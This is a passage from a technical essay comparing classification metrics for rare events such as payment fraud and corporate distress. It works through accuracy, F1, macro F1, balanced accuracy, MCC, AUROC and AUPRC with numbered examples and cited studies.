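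Later papers still differ in the metrics they use. In 2025, *Accept or Deny?* and *TeleAntiFraud-28k* used weighted F1, while Tan and colleagues made fraud the positive class. *V4FinBench*, from 2026, omits MCC but reports accuracy, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), precision, recall and F1. The last three have values that only make sense if they were calculated for the distressed companies. The paper names F1 and AUC as its primary metrics because positives are so rare. Its table shows accuracy and detection diverging as the task gets harder.

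### Forecasting distress up to five years ahead

The strongest conventional models in V4FinBench build many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. For XGBoost, the best known of these models, V4FinBench reports average scores from training and testing on five different splits of the data. The table below shows these scores for each forecasting task, with added columns for the accuracy of a model that flags no company and the accuracy that XGBoost's precision and recall imply, using the identity in the previous section.

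| Forecast | Precision | Recall | Positive-class F1 | Accuracy as printed | Accuracy if nothing is flagged | Accuracy implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.387 | 0.587 | 0.465 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| 1 year ahead | 0.139 | 0.254 | 0.179 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| 2 years ahead | 0.078 | 0.146 | 0.098 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| 3 years ahead | 0.047 | 0.126 | 0.067 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
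| 4 years ahead | 0.037 | 0.106 | 0.053 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| 5 years ahead | 0.037 | 0.071 | 0.045 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.995 |

Positive-class F1 falls from 0.465 for the current year to 0.098 for two years ahead, while the reported accuracy stays at 0.997. Beyond two years, accuracy rises slightly because distressed companies become rarer in the longer-range tasks. Weighted F1 would have been almost as insensitive, falling from 0.996 to 0.994 when calculated from the same precision and recall.

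Each test split for the current year has about 717 distressed companies, and XGBoost finds roughly 420 of them, with 670 false alarms. For forecasts two years ahead, each split has about 475 distressed companies, and the model finds roughly 70, with 820 false alarms. Lower prevalence explains part of the fall in precision, but recall does not depend on prevalence, and it drops from 0.587 to 0.146. The two-year forecasts still contain some information, since a flagged company is about 30 times as likely to be distressed as one picked at random.

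Accuracy is also a poor way to compare models on the same task. In the one-year-ahead task, XGBoost, CatBoost, LightGBM, a neural network and logistic regression all have an accuracy of 0.997, but their F1 scores range from 0.093 for logistic regression to 0.181 for LightGBM. In the current-year task, random forest has the lowest accuracy of the six conventional models, 0.986, but its F1 of 0.355 is well above those of the neural network (0.258) and logistic regression (0.252), which both have an accuracy of 0.996.

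### Do the columns use different thresholds?

The last column of the table does not match the printed accuracy. One year ahead, a precision of 0.139 and a recall of 0.254 imply an accuracy of about 0.993, not the printed 0.997. The error rate is then about 0.7% instead of 0.3%.

Neither rounding nor averaging over five splits can explain the gap. XGBoost's precision is 0.139, and any model with precision below 0.5 is less accurate than one that flags nothing. At that precision, XGBoost's accuracy could round to 0.997 only if it found at most 3% of the distressed companies. It found 25%, and its recall varied by only about four percentage points between splits.

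The most likely explanation is that the accuracy column uses the default threshold of 0.5, while precision, recall and F1 use the threshold tuned on the validation records. XGBoost was trained on data in which about 0.3% of companies were distressed, so it would rarely give a company a probability of distress above 0.5. At that threshold it would flag hardly any companies, and its accuracy would match that of a model that flags none, as it does in the table from one year ahead onwards.

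The results for TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many small tables, support this explanation because its printed accuracy is lower than its precision and recall imply, rather than higher. The compilers fine-tuned one version on data from which they had removed most of the healthy companies, leaving about three for each distressed one. A model trained on such data gives much higher probabilities of distress, so a threshold of 0.5 should produce far too many false alarms. For predictions one year ahead, its precision of 0.130 and recall of 0.246 again imply an accuracy of about 0.993, but the printed figure is 0.947.

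The paper describes only the tuned threshold, so the second threshold is an inference. If the inference is right, the accuracy in each row was computed from a different set of flags than the precision and recall beside it. TabPFN's accuracy of 0.947 would then reflect thousands of false alarms that the model did not raise at the tuned threshold.

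## Per-class scores, macro F1, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

Researchers who stop using accuracy and weighted F1 usually replace them with one of four scores: F1 for the rare class alone, macro F1, balanced accuracy or MCC. Setting A, which flags nothing, ranks last of the three settings in the running example on all four scores. Which of the other two settings ranks first depends on the score.

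| | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught, out of 200 | 0 | 120 | 160 |
| False alarms | 0 | 180 | 1,840 |
| Precision | undefined | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Recall | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Positive-class F1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Macro F1 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Setting C catches 40 more frauds than Setting B but raises 1,660 more false alarms. Balanced accuracy is higher for C, while the other three scores are higher for B, so a company that uses one of these scores to pick its threshold is implicitly choosing how many extra false alarms to accept for each additional fraud caught.

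### F1 for the rare class

Ranking models requires a single number, so precision and recall for frauds are usually combined into F1, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The denominator is the number of flags plus the number of frauds. F1 falls from 240/500 in Setting B to 320/2,200 in Setting C because the denominator more than quadruples while the numerator grows by a third.

More generally, lowering the threshold raises F1 only if the share of frauds among the newly flagged records is more than half the current F1. Lowering it from Setting B would raise F1 only if at least 24% of the new flags were frauds. The actual share is 40 in 1,700, or 2.4%.

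A variant called F-beta lets the user give recall more weight. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh et al., 2025) lists F2 as the standard choice when recall matters more than precision. But Setting B still has a higher F2 than Setting C, 0.55 compared with 0.29. Setting C scores higher only when beta is above about 4.9, far outside the usual range.

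A classifier that flags no records has a positive-class F1 of 0, while one that flags every record has an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the prevalence. No method of random flagging does better than that on average. This baseline is 0.004 in the running example, so almost any F1 worth reporting beats it. On a test set with equal classes it is 0.667, as *M-ArtAgent* (2026), a paper on detecting influence between artists, points out for its own benchmark. An F1 of 0.60 can therefore be excellent when positives are rare, but on a balanced test set it is lower than the score from flagging every record.

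F1 does not depend on true negatives. If the payment company adds 900,000 legitimate payments to its test and the model flags none of them, the false positive rate drops to about a tenth of its old value, but F1 stays at 0.48. Powers considers this one of F1's flaws but grants that the measure is "not unreasonable" for someone interested in only one class. Fraud alerts come close to that case, since precision already reflects the false alarms.

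The choice of positive class causes more trouble in practice. In Chicco and Jurman's medical example, a classifier labels nearly everyone sick, and its F1 drops from 0.95 to 0 if the healthy are the positive class. Lending papers can treat either good or bad borrowers as the positive class. Beddar-Wiesing and colleagues describe rejecting a creditworthy customer as a false negative, so their positive class is the good borrower.

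### Macro F1 and its namesake

Macro F1 averages the F1 of both classes with equal weight. When events are rare, the majority-class F1 is close to 1 for any model that flags few records, so macro F1 is roughly 0.5 plus half the positive-class F1. For Setting B, that gives 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.74. Macro F1 therefore adds little information to the positive-class F1 but makes the model look much better.

A model that always predicts "no" has a macro F1 of (1 − π)/(2 − π), where π is the share of positives. This is one third when the classes are equal in size and approaches 0.5 as positives become rarer. A fraud paper that reports a macro F1 of 0.50 may therefore be describing a model that never raised an alert.

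There is also a second formula with the same name. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found both in published work:

- the average of the F1 scores, which computes F1 for each class and then takes the plain average;
- the F1 of the averages, which first averages precision over the classes, then averages recall over the classes, and takes the harmonic mean of those two numbers.

The F1 of the averages is never lower than the average of the per-class F1s, and Opitz and Burst prove that the gap can come arbitrarily close to 0.5. One of their examples can be restated in terms of fraud. A test has 100 frauds and 10,100 honest payments, and the model catches every fraud but also flags 10,000 of the honest payments. Precision is 0.0099 for frauds and 1 for honest payments, while recall is 1 for frauds and 0.0099 for honest payments. Each class therefore has an F1 of about 0.02,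 as does the average of the two. But precision and recall both average 0.505 across the classes, so the F1 of the averages is 0.505.

In the running example, the two formulas nearly agree for Setting B (0.74 and 0.75) but differ for Setting C (0.57 and 0.67), because its precision and recall are far apart. When Opitz and Burst scored random guesses on 1,000 generated datasets with a 95/5 split, the average of the F1 scores never went much above 0.41, while the F1 of the averages reached about 0.56. They recommend the average of the F1 scores, and the rest of this discussion uses that definition.

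Researchers often don't say which version of macro F1 they used. Opitz later read 42 overview papers from SemEval, a yearly series of contests in language processing. Macro F1 was the most common metric, and fewer than a quarter of the papers gave a formula for their metric. One team trained and tuned its system without knowing that the organisers were using the other version of macro F1.

### Balanced accuracy

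Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the two recalls:

balanced accuracy = (recall on frauds + recall on honest payments) / 2

Opitz interprets balanced accuracy as the chance that the model correctly classifies a record drawn at random from a class chosen by coin toss. A model that always predicts the same class scores 0.5, as does random guessing on average. Each class's recall is computed only from that class's records, so the score does not change when the class shares change, provided the model's error rates within each class stay the same.

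Many papers use Youden's J, or informedness, which is equivalent to balanced accuracy. It equals recall minus the false positive rate, or 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) explains J with students who copy a quarter, half or three quarters of the correct answers in a yes/no exam and guess the rest. On average, a student's J equals the fraction copied, however many of the correct answers are "yes".

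Setting C scores well because balanced accuracy divides the errors in each class by the size of that class. Catching a fraud adds 1/200 to the recall for frauds, while a false alarm subtracts only 1/99,800 from the recall for honest payments. One extra fraud caught therefore offsets 499 false alarms, and Setting C adds only about 42 for each extra fraud it catches. Although 92% of its alerts are false, they barely lower the score because those 1,840 false alarms are just 1.8% of the honest payments.

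Lowering the alert threshold raises balanced accuracy as long as the newly flagged records contain a higher share of fraud than the 0.2% in the data as a whole. The score would still rise if an analyst had to open 400 more alerts to find one more fraud.

Balanced accuracy can make a model look much better than it is. CALM scored 0.97 on the Credit Card Fraud test, although 121 of the 124 transactions it flagged as fraud were legitimate.

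Some researchers replace the plain average of the two recalls with their geometric mean, the square root of their product. A constant classifier then scores 0 instead of 0.5, which is easier to interpret. The geometric mean still does not solve the problem of false alarms, with Setting B scoring 0.77 and Setting C 0.89.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

MCC is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the predictions, with both written as 0s and 1s:

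MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For a constant classifier, the numerator of MCC and one of the brackets in its denominator are both zero, so MCC is 0/0. Chicco and Jurman replace the zero counts with a very small number and let it approach 0, which makes MCC approach 0 too. Setting A's MCC of 0 follows this convention. Swapping the positive and negative classes does not change MCC, which is −0.03 in the example where nearly everyone is called sick.

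Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman rewrite the formula in a way that makes its behaviour easier to follow. If β is the share of records that the model flags, then

MCC = J × √[π(1 − π) / (β(1 − β))]

When frauds are rare, the square root is below 1 if the model flags more records than there are frauds. Setting B flags 300 payments against 200 frauds, so its Matthews correlation is 0.598 × 0.817 = 0.49. Setting C flags 2,000, so its correlation is 0.782 × 0.319 = 0.25. Setting C scores lower despite its higher J because it flags ten times as many payments as there are frauds.

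For rare events, the square root of precision × recall approximates MCC. It is the limit MCC approaches as the number of true negatives grows, which Chicco and Jurman also derive. For Settings B and C the approximation gives 0.490 and 0.253, against exact values of 0.489 and 0.249. True negatives therefore have almost no influence on MCC for fraud data, even though the formula includes them. Since MCC is then close to the geometric mean of precision and recall, and F1 is their harmonic mean, it is unsurprising that both put Setting B first.

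The two means diverge when precision and recall are very unequal. A model that flags a single payment, correctly, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.005. Its F1 is 0.01 and its MCC is 0.07, which is still low but a lot for one lucky flag.

MCC also rewards lopsided predictions on balanced data. Take 100 frauds and 100 honest payments:

- Model X catches 70 frauds and raises 30 false alarms.
- Model Y catches 40 frauds and raises none.

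Both models make 60 errors and have a balanced accuracy of 0.70, but MCC is 0.40 for X and 0.50 for Y. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) derives from the same factorisation that, when two systems have equal J, the one whose predictions are split more unevenly between the classes has the higher MCC. Opitz raises the same objection and adds that the effect occurs whether or not the data are imbalanced.

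A model with a low MCC can also be much better than guessing. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman give the example of a medical test for 100,001 people, 101 of whom are sick. The test finds 100 of the sick and wrongly flags 5,000 of the healthy. Its MCC is 0.136, but its J is 0.94, and a person who tests positive is 19 times as likely to be sick as the average person tested. The example resembles Setting C, where a flagged payment is 40 times as likely to be fraudulent as an average one.

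MCC can also be misread because papers don't all report it on the same scale. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) rescales it to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 is the chance level. On that scale, Setting A has an MCC of 0.50 and Setting C has 0.62.

### What happens as frauds become rarer

The next table keeps the error rates of Settings B and C fixed and changes only the prevalence.

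| Prevalence | F1, B | F1, C | MCC, B | MCC, C | Balanced accuracy, B | Balanced accuracy, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.2% | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

At a prevalence of 10%, similar to a loan portfolio, Setting C scores best on every metric. At 2%, Setting B scores best on F1, macro F1 and MCC. Hermary and colleagues found a similar pattern when they computed scores over all combinations of recall and false positive rate. F1, MCC and two curve-based measures behaved much alike when anomalies made up 10 to 28% of the data, but much less so when they made up under 6%. The choice of metric therefore matters most when positives are rare, as in fraud detection.

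As the prevalence changes, MCC for Setting B rises from 0.65 to 0.75 and then falls. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) shows that, on a plot of recall against false positive rate, points with equal MCC lie on ellipses whose shape changes with the prevalence.

This makes MCC poorly suited to comparing results from different datasets. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman advise comparing J instead. They give the example of two published classifiers for the same disease. One gets 70% of each class right on balanced data and has an MCC of 0.4. The other gets 80% of each class right on data with 5% positives and has an MCC of 0.3. The second has the lower MCC even though it is better on both classes.

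Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, study the effect of choosing a classification threshold by MCC. They generated 100,000 records from two overlapping groups, fitted a logistic regression, and picked the threshold with the highest MCC, then repeated the procedure with a smaller positive group. Recall at the chosen threshold fell from 0.767 with 30% positives to 0.315 with 1% positives. Choosing the threshold by F-beta scores led to the same decline, and Holzmann and Klar conclude that these metrics favour classifiers that ignore the minority class.

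Holzmann and Klar propose modified versions with an adjustable parameter that prevents this. At 1% positives, one modified MCC leads to a recall of 0.704, but precision falls from about 35% to about 9%, based on the error rates they report. Whether that is an improvement depends on why positives are scarce. They have in mind data where the analyst set the class shares while collecting the sample, so the shares don't reflect how common positives are in the population. If fraud really is that rare, each additional flag is more likely to be a false alarm, and it is sensible to flag fewer records.

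### Five properties of a metric

Monotonicity, which weighted F1 lacks, is one of five properties that Opitz checks in common metrics. The other four are:

- **class sensitivity**: the effect of a right or wrong answer can depend on which class it concerns;
- **class decomposability**: the score is an unweighted average of one score per class;
- **prevalence invariance**: making a class larger or smaller, with the same error rates inside it, leaves the score unchanged;
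- **chance correction**: the number of classes alone is enough to know the highest score that random guessing can be expected to reach.

| Metric | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Decomposable | Prevalence-invariant | Chance-corrected (two classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Weighted F1 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Macro F1, average of F1 scores | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, at most 0.5 |
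| Macro F1, F1 of averages | yes | yes | no | no | yes, 0.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, 0.5 |
| MCC | no | yes | no | no | yes, 0 |

Positive-class F1 is not in Opitz's comparison. By the same definitions it is monotonic and class-sensitive and lacks the other three.

The "no" for MCC under monotonicity applies only to tasks with three or more classes. With two classes, an extra error reduces the numerator or leaves it unchanged while the denominator grows, so an MCC above zero must fall. The "no" is therefore irrelevant to fraud and default prediction, which have two classes.

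Balanced accuracy is the only one of these metrics with all five properties, and Opitz suggests it may be a good pick, especially when the class shares in use are uncertain. But having all five doesn't settle whether it suits rare events. Prevalence invariance is why Setting C scores 0.89 even though 92% of its alerts are false. The share of false alerts depends on how many honest payments there are for each fraud, and balanced accuracy ignores that ratio. Opitz also shows that any metric can be made prevalence-invariant by first rescaling the confusion matrix so that both classes are equally large. Accuracy then becomes balanced accuracy, and weighted F1 becomes macro F1.

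### The dispute over a single best number

Chicco and Jurman have argued most persistently for a single metric, MCC. In 2020 they wrote that "all scientific communities" should prefer it to accuracy and F1. They made the same case against balanced accuracy in a 2021 paper with Tötsch, and against AUROC in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023). *SoftMCC* (2026) lists several studies by others that also found MCC more reliable than accuracy on imbalanced data, along with surveys concluding that the choice of metric must depend on prevalence and on how the threshold is set.

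Their main argument is that a high MCC guarantees high recall and high precision for both classes, which makes four rates in all. High balanced accuracy guarantees only three of them, and high F1 or accuracy only two. This is a good reason to use MCC when both classes matter equally and the reader wants a single check that positive and negative predictions are both trustworthy on the data at hand.

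The guarantee is less useful on fraud data because both rates for honest payments are above 0.98 in all three settings, including the one that detects nothing. MCC therefore mainly reflects precision and recall for fraud, and a low MCC does not show which of the two is low. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* rejects MCC for a different reason. The paper assumes that the purpose is to make decisions with consequences, and so argues for scoring the expected cost of the errors directly.

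The strongest recent case for balanced accuracy comes from a different task. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, study language models that act as judges, labelling the answers of other models as, say, safe or in violation of a policy. Developers use the labels to compare how often two models misbehave, so no one acts on an individual flag. If the true rate of violations is x, the judge will measure

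recall × x + false positive rate × (1 − x)

When the true rates of two models differ by some amount, their measured rates differ by J times that amount. False alarms add about the same amount to both measured rates and largely cancel out in the comparison, so precision matters much less here than it does to a fraud analyst.

In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 answers were violations. Judge A had a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.32, and Judge B had 0.57 and 0.41. Accuracy, F1 and macro F1 are all higher for Judge B, but balanced accuracy is higher for Judge A, at 0.81 compared with 0.75. They left out MCC, which is nearly equal for the two judges, at 0.43 and 0.42. They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked the models best 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulation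 drew each judge's recall and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing, and the gaps might be smaller with a realistic shortlist.

J also leaves out sampling noise. A judge's measured rate varies from sample to sample in proportion to √[β(1 − β)], which grows as the judge flags more records, up to half of them. Dividing J by this noise gives MCC, apart from a factor that is the same for every judge tested at the same prevalence. MCC is therefore the better guide for detecting a small difference from a limited sample, even for Collot and colleagues' purpose, as long as the labelled test set has about the same prevalence as the data to be compared.

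Suppose the payment company in the running example wants to know whether fraud is slightly more common in one country than in another, and compares the share of payments flagged in each. Setting C preserves 78% of the true difference and Setting B only 60%. But Setting C's flags are mostly false alarms, and their random variation obscures a small difference. The company would need almost four times as many transactions to detect it with Setting C as with Setting B.

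## Precision-recall and ROC curves

Precision, recall, F1 and MCC describe a model at one threshold. A curve covers every threshold, so researchers can use it to compare models before anyone decides how many records to flag. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. AUROC and AUPRC are the areas under the two curves.

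### From a ranked list to two curves

Both curves depend only on the order in which the model ranks the records. Suppose a model scores 14 payments, 4 of them fraudulent, and the frauds rank 1st, 2nd, 4th and 10th from highest score to lowest. The threshold starts above every score and drops past one payment at a time. The table shows the main steps.

| Payments flagged | Last one added | Frauds caught | False alarms | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
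|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fraud | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | fraud | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | honest | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | fraud | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 9 | honest | 3 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 10 | fraud | 4 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 14 | honest | 4 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.29 |

On the ROC plot, each fraud moves the curve up by a quarter and each honest payment moves it right by a tenth. The area under the curve (AUROC) is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1.00 = 0.825. This equals the share of fraud-honest pairs in which the fraud has the higher score, which is 33 of 40. AUROC is therefore the chance that a random fraud scores above a random honest payment, with ties counting as half.

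The precision-recall curve is jagged because precision drops with each honest payment and usually jumps with each fraud. The usual way to compute AUPRC is average precision, the mean of the precisions at each fraud's place in the list: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.79.

A model that outputs only yes or no gives a single point on each plot, so drawing a curve for a language model requires some kind of score.

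### The running example on both plots

On the ROC plot, Setting B has a false positive rate of 0.0018 and a recall of 0.60, and Setting C has 0.018 and 0.80. If straight lines join these two points to each other and to the corners of the plot, the area underneath is 0.896. (With more thresholds the curve would probably bulge above those lines, so the true AUROC may be a little higher.)

An AUROC of 0.90 means that a random fraud outranks a random honest payment nine times in ten, but Setting C, with that AUROC, still needs 2,000 alerts to catch 80% of the frauds. The precision-recall plot makes this problem obvious, because Setting C lies near the bottom, at a precision of 0.08. On the ROC plot, the part of the curve covering those 2,000 alerts fits into the leftmost 2% of the width.

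Most of the AUROC therefore depends on thresholds that the company would never use. The AUROC is 0.104 below a perfect 1, and about 98% of that shortfall comes from the 40 frauds that even Setting C misses. AUPRC depends mostly on the top of the list. It is about 0.27, of which 0.24 comes from the 120 frauds that Setting B catches.

### What would a random ranking score?

A model that ranks records at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence. Its AUPRC is about equal to the prevalence, because a random selection of payments contains the same share of fraud as the whole test set. In the running example, that baseline is 0.002, so an AUPRC of 0.27 is about 135 times the chance level.

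The AUROC of a single random ranking can be far from 0.5. Hermary and colleagues scored random predictions 100 times at each of many class ratios. AUROC averaged 0.5 at every ratio, but at the most extreme ratios the runs that scored above 0.5 exceeded it by up to about 0.25 on average. We would expect a gap that large from a test with a single record in the rare class, where a random ranking is equally likely to produce any AUROC from 0 to 1. With n positives and many negatives, the standard deviation of a random model's AUROC is about √(1/(12n)). This is 0.02 for the 200 frauds of the running example and 0.17 for the three frauds in the Credit Card Fraud test set of Feng and colleagues, on which a useless model could easily score 0.70.

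AUPRC is not comparable between datasets with different shares of positives because its baseline changes with prevalence. If Settings B and C kept their error rates but fraud made up 2% of payments instead of 0.2%, AUPRC would rise from 0.27 to 0.66. With equal classes, it would be 0.93. AUROC would stay at 0.896 in all three cases. Dividing AUPRC by the prevalence doesn't make it comparable either, since the ratio for the same model would fall from 136 to 33 to 1.9.

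### Why average precision instead of straight lines

A company could operate at any point on the straight line between two points on the ROC plot. For example, it could keep the 300 alerts of Setting B and add a random half of the 1,700 further alerts in Setting C. On average, it would catch 20 more frauds and raise 830 more false alarms than Setting B, which puts it exactly halfway between the two points.

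On the precision-recall plot, the same policy does not fall on the straight line. It has a recall of 140/200 = 0.70 and a precision of 140/1,150 = 0.12, whereas the midpoint of the line between B and C has a precision of 0.24. Straight lines therefore overstate precision. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give the correct formula for moving from point 1 to point 2 by catching x more positives:

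precision = (TP₁ + x) / [TP₁ + x + FP₁ + x × (FP₂ − FP₁)/(TP₂ − TP₁)]

Average precision avoids the question by not interpolating at all. It multiplies each increase in recall by the precision at the new threshold and adds up the results. For a model with thousands of distinct scores the choice of method makes little difference, but it matters when there are few points:

| Method, using only Settings B and C | AUPRC |
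|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.26 |
| Correct interpolation | 0.27 |
| Straight lines, flat before Setting B | 0.30 |
| Straight lines, starting from a precision of 1 | 0.48 |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make because scikit-learn adds a point with precision 1 and recall 0 to every curve. Applying the ordinary trapezoid rule then gives almost twice the right answer here. According to *Precrec*, a paper on software for drawing both curves, existing tools tend to neglect such details. A paper that reports "PR-AUC" should state which method its software used, especially if the model produces only a few distinct scores.

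### The Gini coefficient and bank supervisors

Credit-risk teams often report AUROC in another form, the Gini coefficient:

Gini = 2 × AUROC − 1

The Gini coefficient equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The fraud model's AUROC of 0.896 corresponds to a Gini of 0.79. A lender that already reports AUROC adds no information by also reporting Gini.

Supervisors also rely on AUROC. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, sets out the tests for default models in its *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019). AUROC is the only measure in those tests for discriminatory power, meaning how well a rating separates riskier customers from safer ones. To calculate it, a bank compares every customer who defaulted during the year with every customer who did not. A pair counts 1 if the defaulter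 had the worse rating, 0.5 if the ratings were equal and 0 otherwise, and AUROC is the average over all pairs.

The bank then subtracts the result from the AUROC at the model's initial validation and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the current AUROC, to test whether the drop is larger than chance would explain. If there were few defaults, the bank may pool three years of data. For models that predict how much of a defaulted loan the bank will lose, the ECB asks for a generalised AUC. This is computed from a rank correlation called Somers' D as (D + 1)/2, the same formula that converts a Gini coefficient to an AUROC.

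According to the ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024), large banks must report validation results for all their approved internal models, including those for credit risk. AUROC suits these reports because a bank can compare it across years even if the default rate changes. AUPRC would rise in a recession simply because more customers default.

### The case for precision-recall plots

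Saito and Rehmsmeier wrote for biologists, who often search for a few genes among thousands of candidates. They simulated two models with an AUROC of 0.8 each, one strong at the top of its ranking and the other weak there. The test had 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives. Their score distributions imply the following numbers of false alarms:

| Positives found | False alarms, model strong at the top | False alarms, model weak at the top |
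|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 260 |
| 500 | 625 | 1,591 |
| 900 | 6,561 | 4,377 |

Someone who can follow up only about a hundred candidates should choose the first model, but AUROC doesn't show this. The ROC plot shows the difference at its left edge, but it looks the same whether there are 1,000 negatives or 10,000. The precision-recall plot changes with the class ratio. At a recall of 0.5, the second model's precision falls from about 0.76 with equal classes to 0.24 with ten negatives for each positive.

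Saito and Rehmsmeier also tested published programs that search for the genes of small RNA molecules. On data from a worm's genome, with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates, RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106. AUROC and AUPRC can therefore rank models differently.

The last row of the table complicates their conclusion, because the model they labelled as having "poor early retrieval" produces about 2,200 fewer false alarms than the other in finding 900 of the 1,000 positives. Which model is better depends on how far down the list the user plans to go, and the class ratio does not determine that.

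### Three theorems about the two areas

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this point and argues against the common claim that AUPRC is the better measure for comparing models whenever positives are rare.

**Theorem 1** writes both areas in terms of false positive rates. Take the score t of each positive record in turn, use it as the threshold, and average over all the positives:

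AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / β(t)]

As before, π is the prevalence and β is the share of records flagged, here at threshold t. The second line follows because precision is 1 minus the share of flags that are false. False alarms make up (1 − π) × FPR of all records and flags make up β, so that share is (1 − π) × FPR/β. For Setting B, precision is 1 − 0.998 × 0.0018/0.003 = 0.40.

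The two formulas differ mainly in the division by β. AUROC weights all false positives equally, while AUPRC gives more weight to those near the top of the list, where few records are flagged. β is 0.003 at Setting B and 0.02 at Setting C.

Theorem 2 concerns the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, which is to swap a positive record with the negative record immediately above it. Every such swap raises AUROC by the same amount, 1 divided by the number of positive-negative pairs, but raises AUPRC more when the two records have higher scores.

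The list of 14 payments has two adjacent pairs in the wrong order, at places 3 and 4 and at places 9 and 10. Swapping either pair raises AUROC from 0.825 to 0.850. Swapping the upper pair raises average precision from 0.788 to 0.850, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.799.

When AUPRC means average precision, correcting a mistake lower in the ranking can raise it more than correcting one higher up. Swapping an honest payment at place k with a fraud at place k + 1 raises average precision by the precision at place k + 1, divided by both k and the number of frauds. The increase is therefore guaranteed to shrink further down the list only if precision falls along the way. Suppose a model ranks four honest payments first, then two frauds, an honest payment and a fraud. Swapping places 4 and 5 adds 0.017 to average precision, while swapping places 7 and 8 adds 0.018. Working fraud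 models rarely produce such rankings. In the running example, a swap near place 300 raises AUPRC about 33 times as much as one near place 2,000.

**Theorem 3** applies this to two groups of people with different prevalence. Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate for group 0. Then

as the prevalence in group 0 approaches 0, the probability that the most valuable correction for AUPRC lies entirely within group 1 approaches 1.

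Records from a group with very few positives get low scores and therefore rank low, where fixing ranking errors barely changes AUPRC. A developer who selects models by AUPRC may therefore choose one that has improved only for the group with more positives.

### Does AUPRC favour one group in practice?

McDermott and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, with a prevalence of 5% in one group and 1% in the other and a starting AUROC of about 0.85. In one experiment, at each of 50 steps, they corrected whichever mistake raised the chosen metric most. In a second, more realistic one, they shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 random ways, kept the best version, and did this 25 times. Both groups improved together when they optimised AUROC. When they optimised AUPRC, the 5% group improved more than the 1% group, whose AUROC fell in the shuffling experiment.

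These datasets were so small that a prevalence of 1% means about two positives per group in the first experiment, which had 200 records per group, and about one in the second, which had 100. The experiments show the direction of the effect, but its size on a real portfolio could be quite different.

The evidence from real data is weaker. The experiments used XGBoost models trained on four public datasets (census incomes, criminal reoffending, law students and hospital patients) and compared groups by sex and by race. They tested whether models with a higher overall AUPRC had a larger gap in favour of the higher-prevalence group than models with a higher overall AUROC. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group where prevalence differed more, and across the eight comparisons the effect grew with the prevalence gap (a rank correlation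 of 0.905). None of the datasets had a prevalence ratio as high as the 5 to 1 of the artificial data, and none concerned fraud or default.

### A claim that outran its sources

McDermott and colleagues also used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is better under class imbalance. They found it in 424 publications, of which 167 cited nothing for it and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. They distinguish between a curve, which helps people see how a model will behave in use, and the area under it, which is mainly used to rank models. Saito and Rehmsmeier's argument that precision-recall plots are more informative therefore does not show that AUPRC ranks models better.

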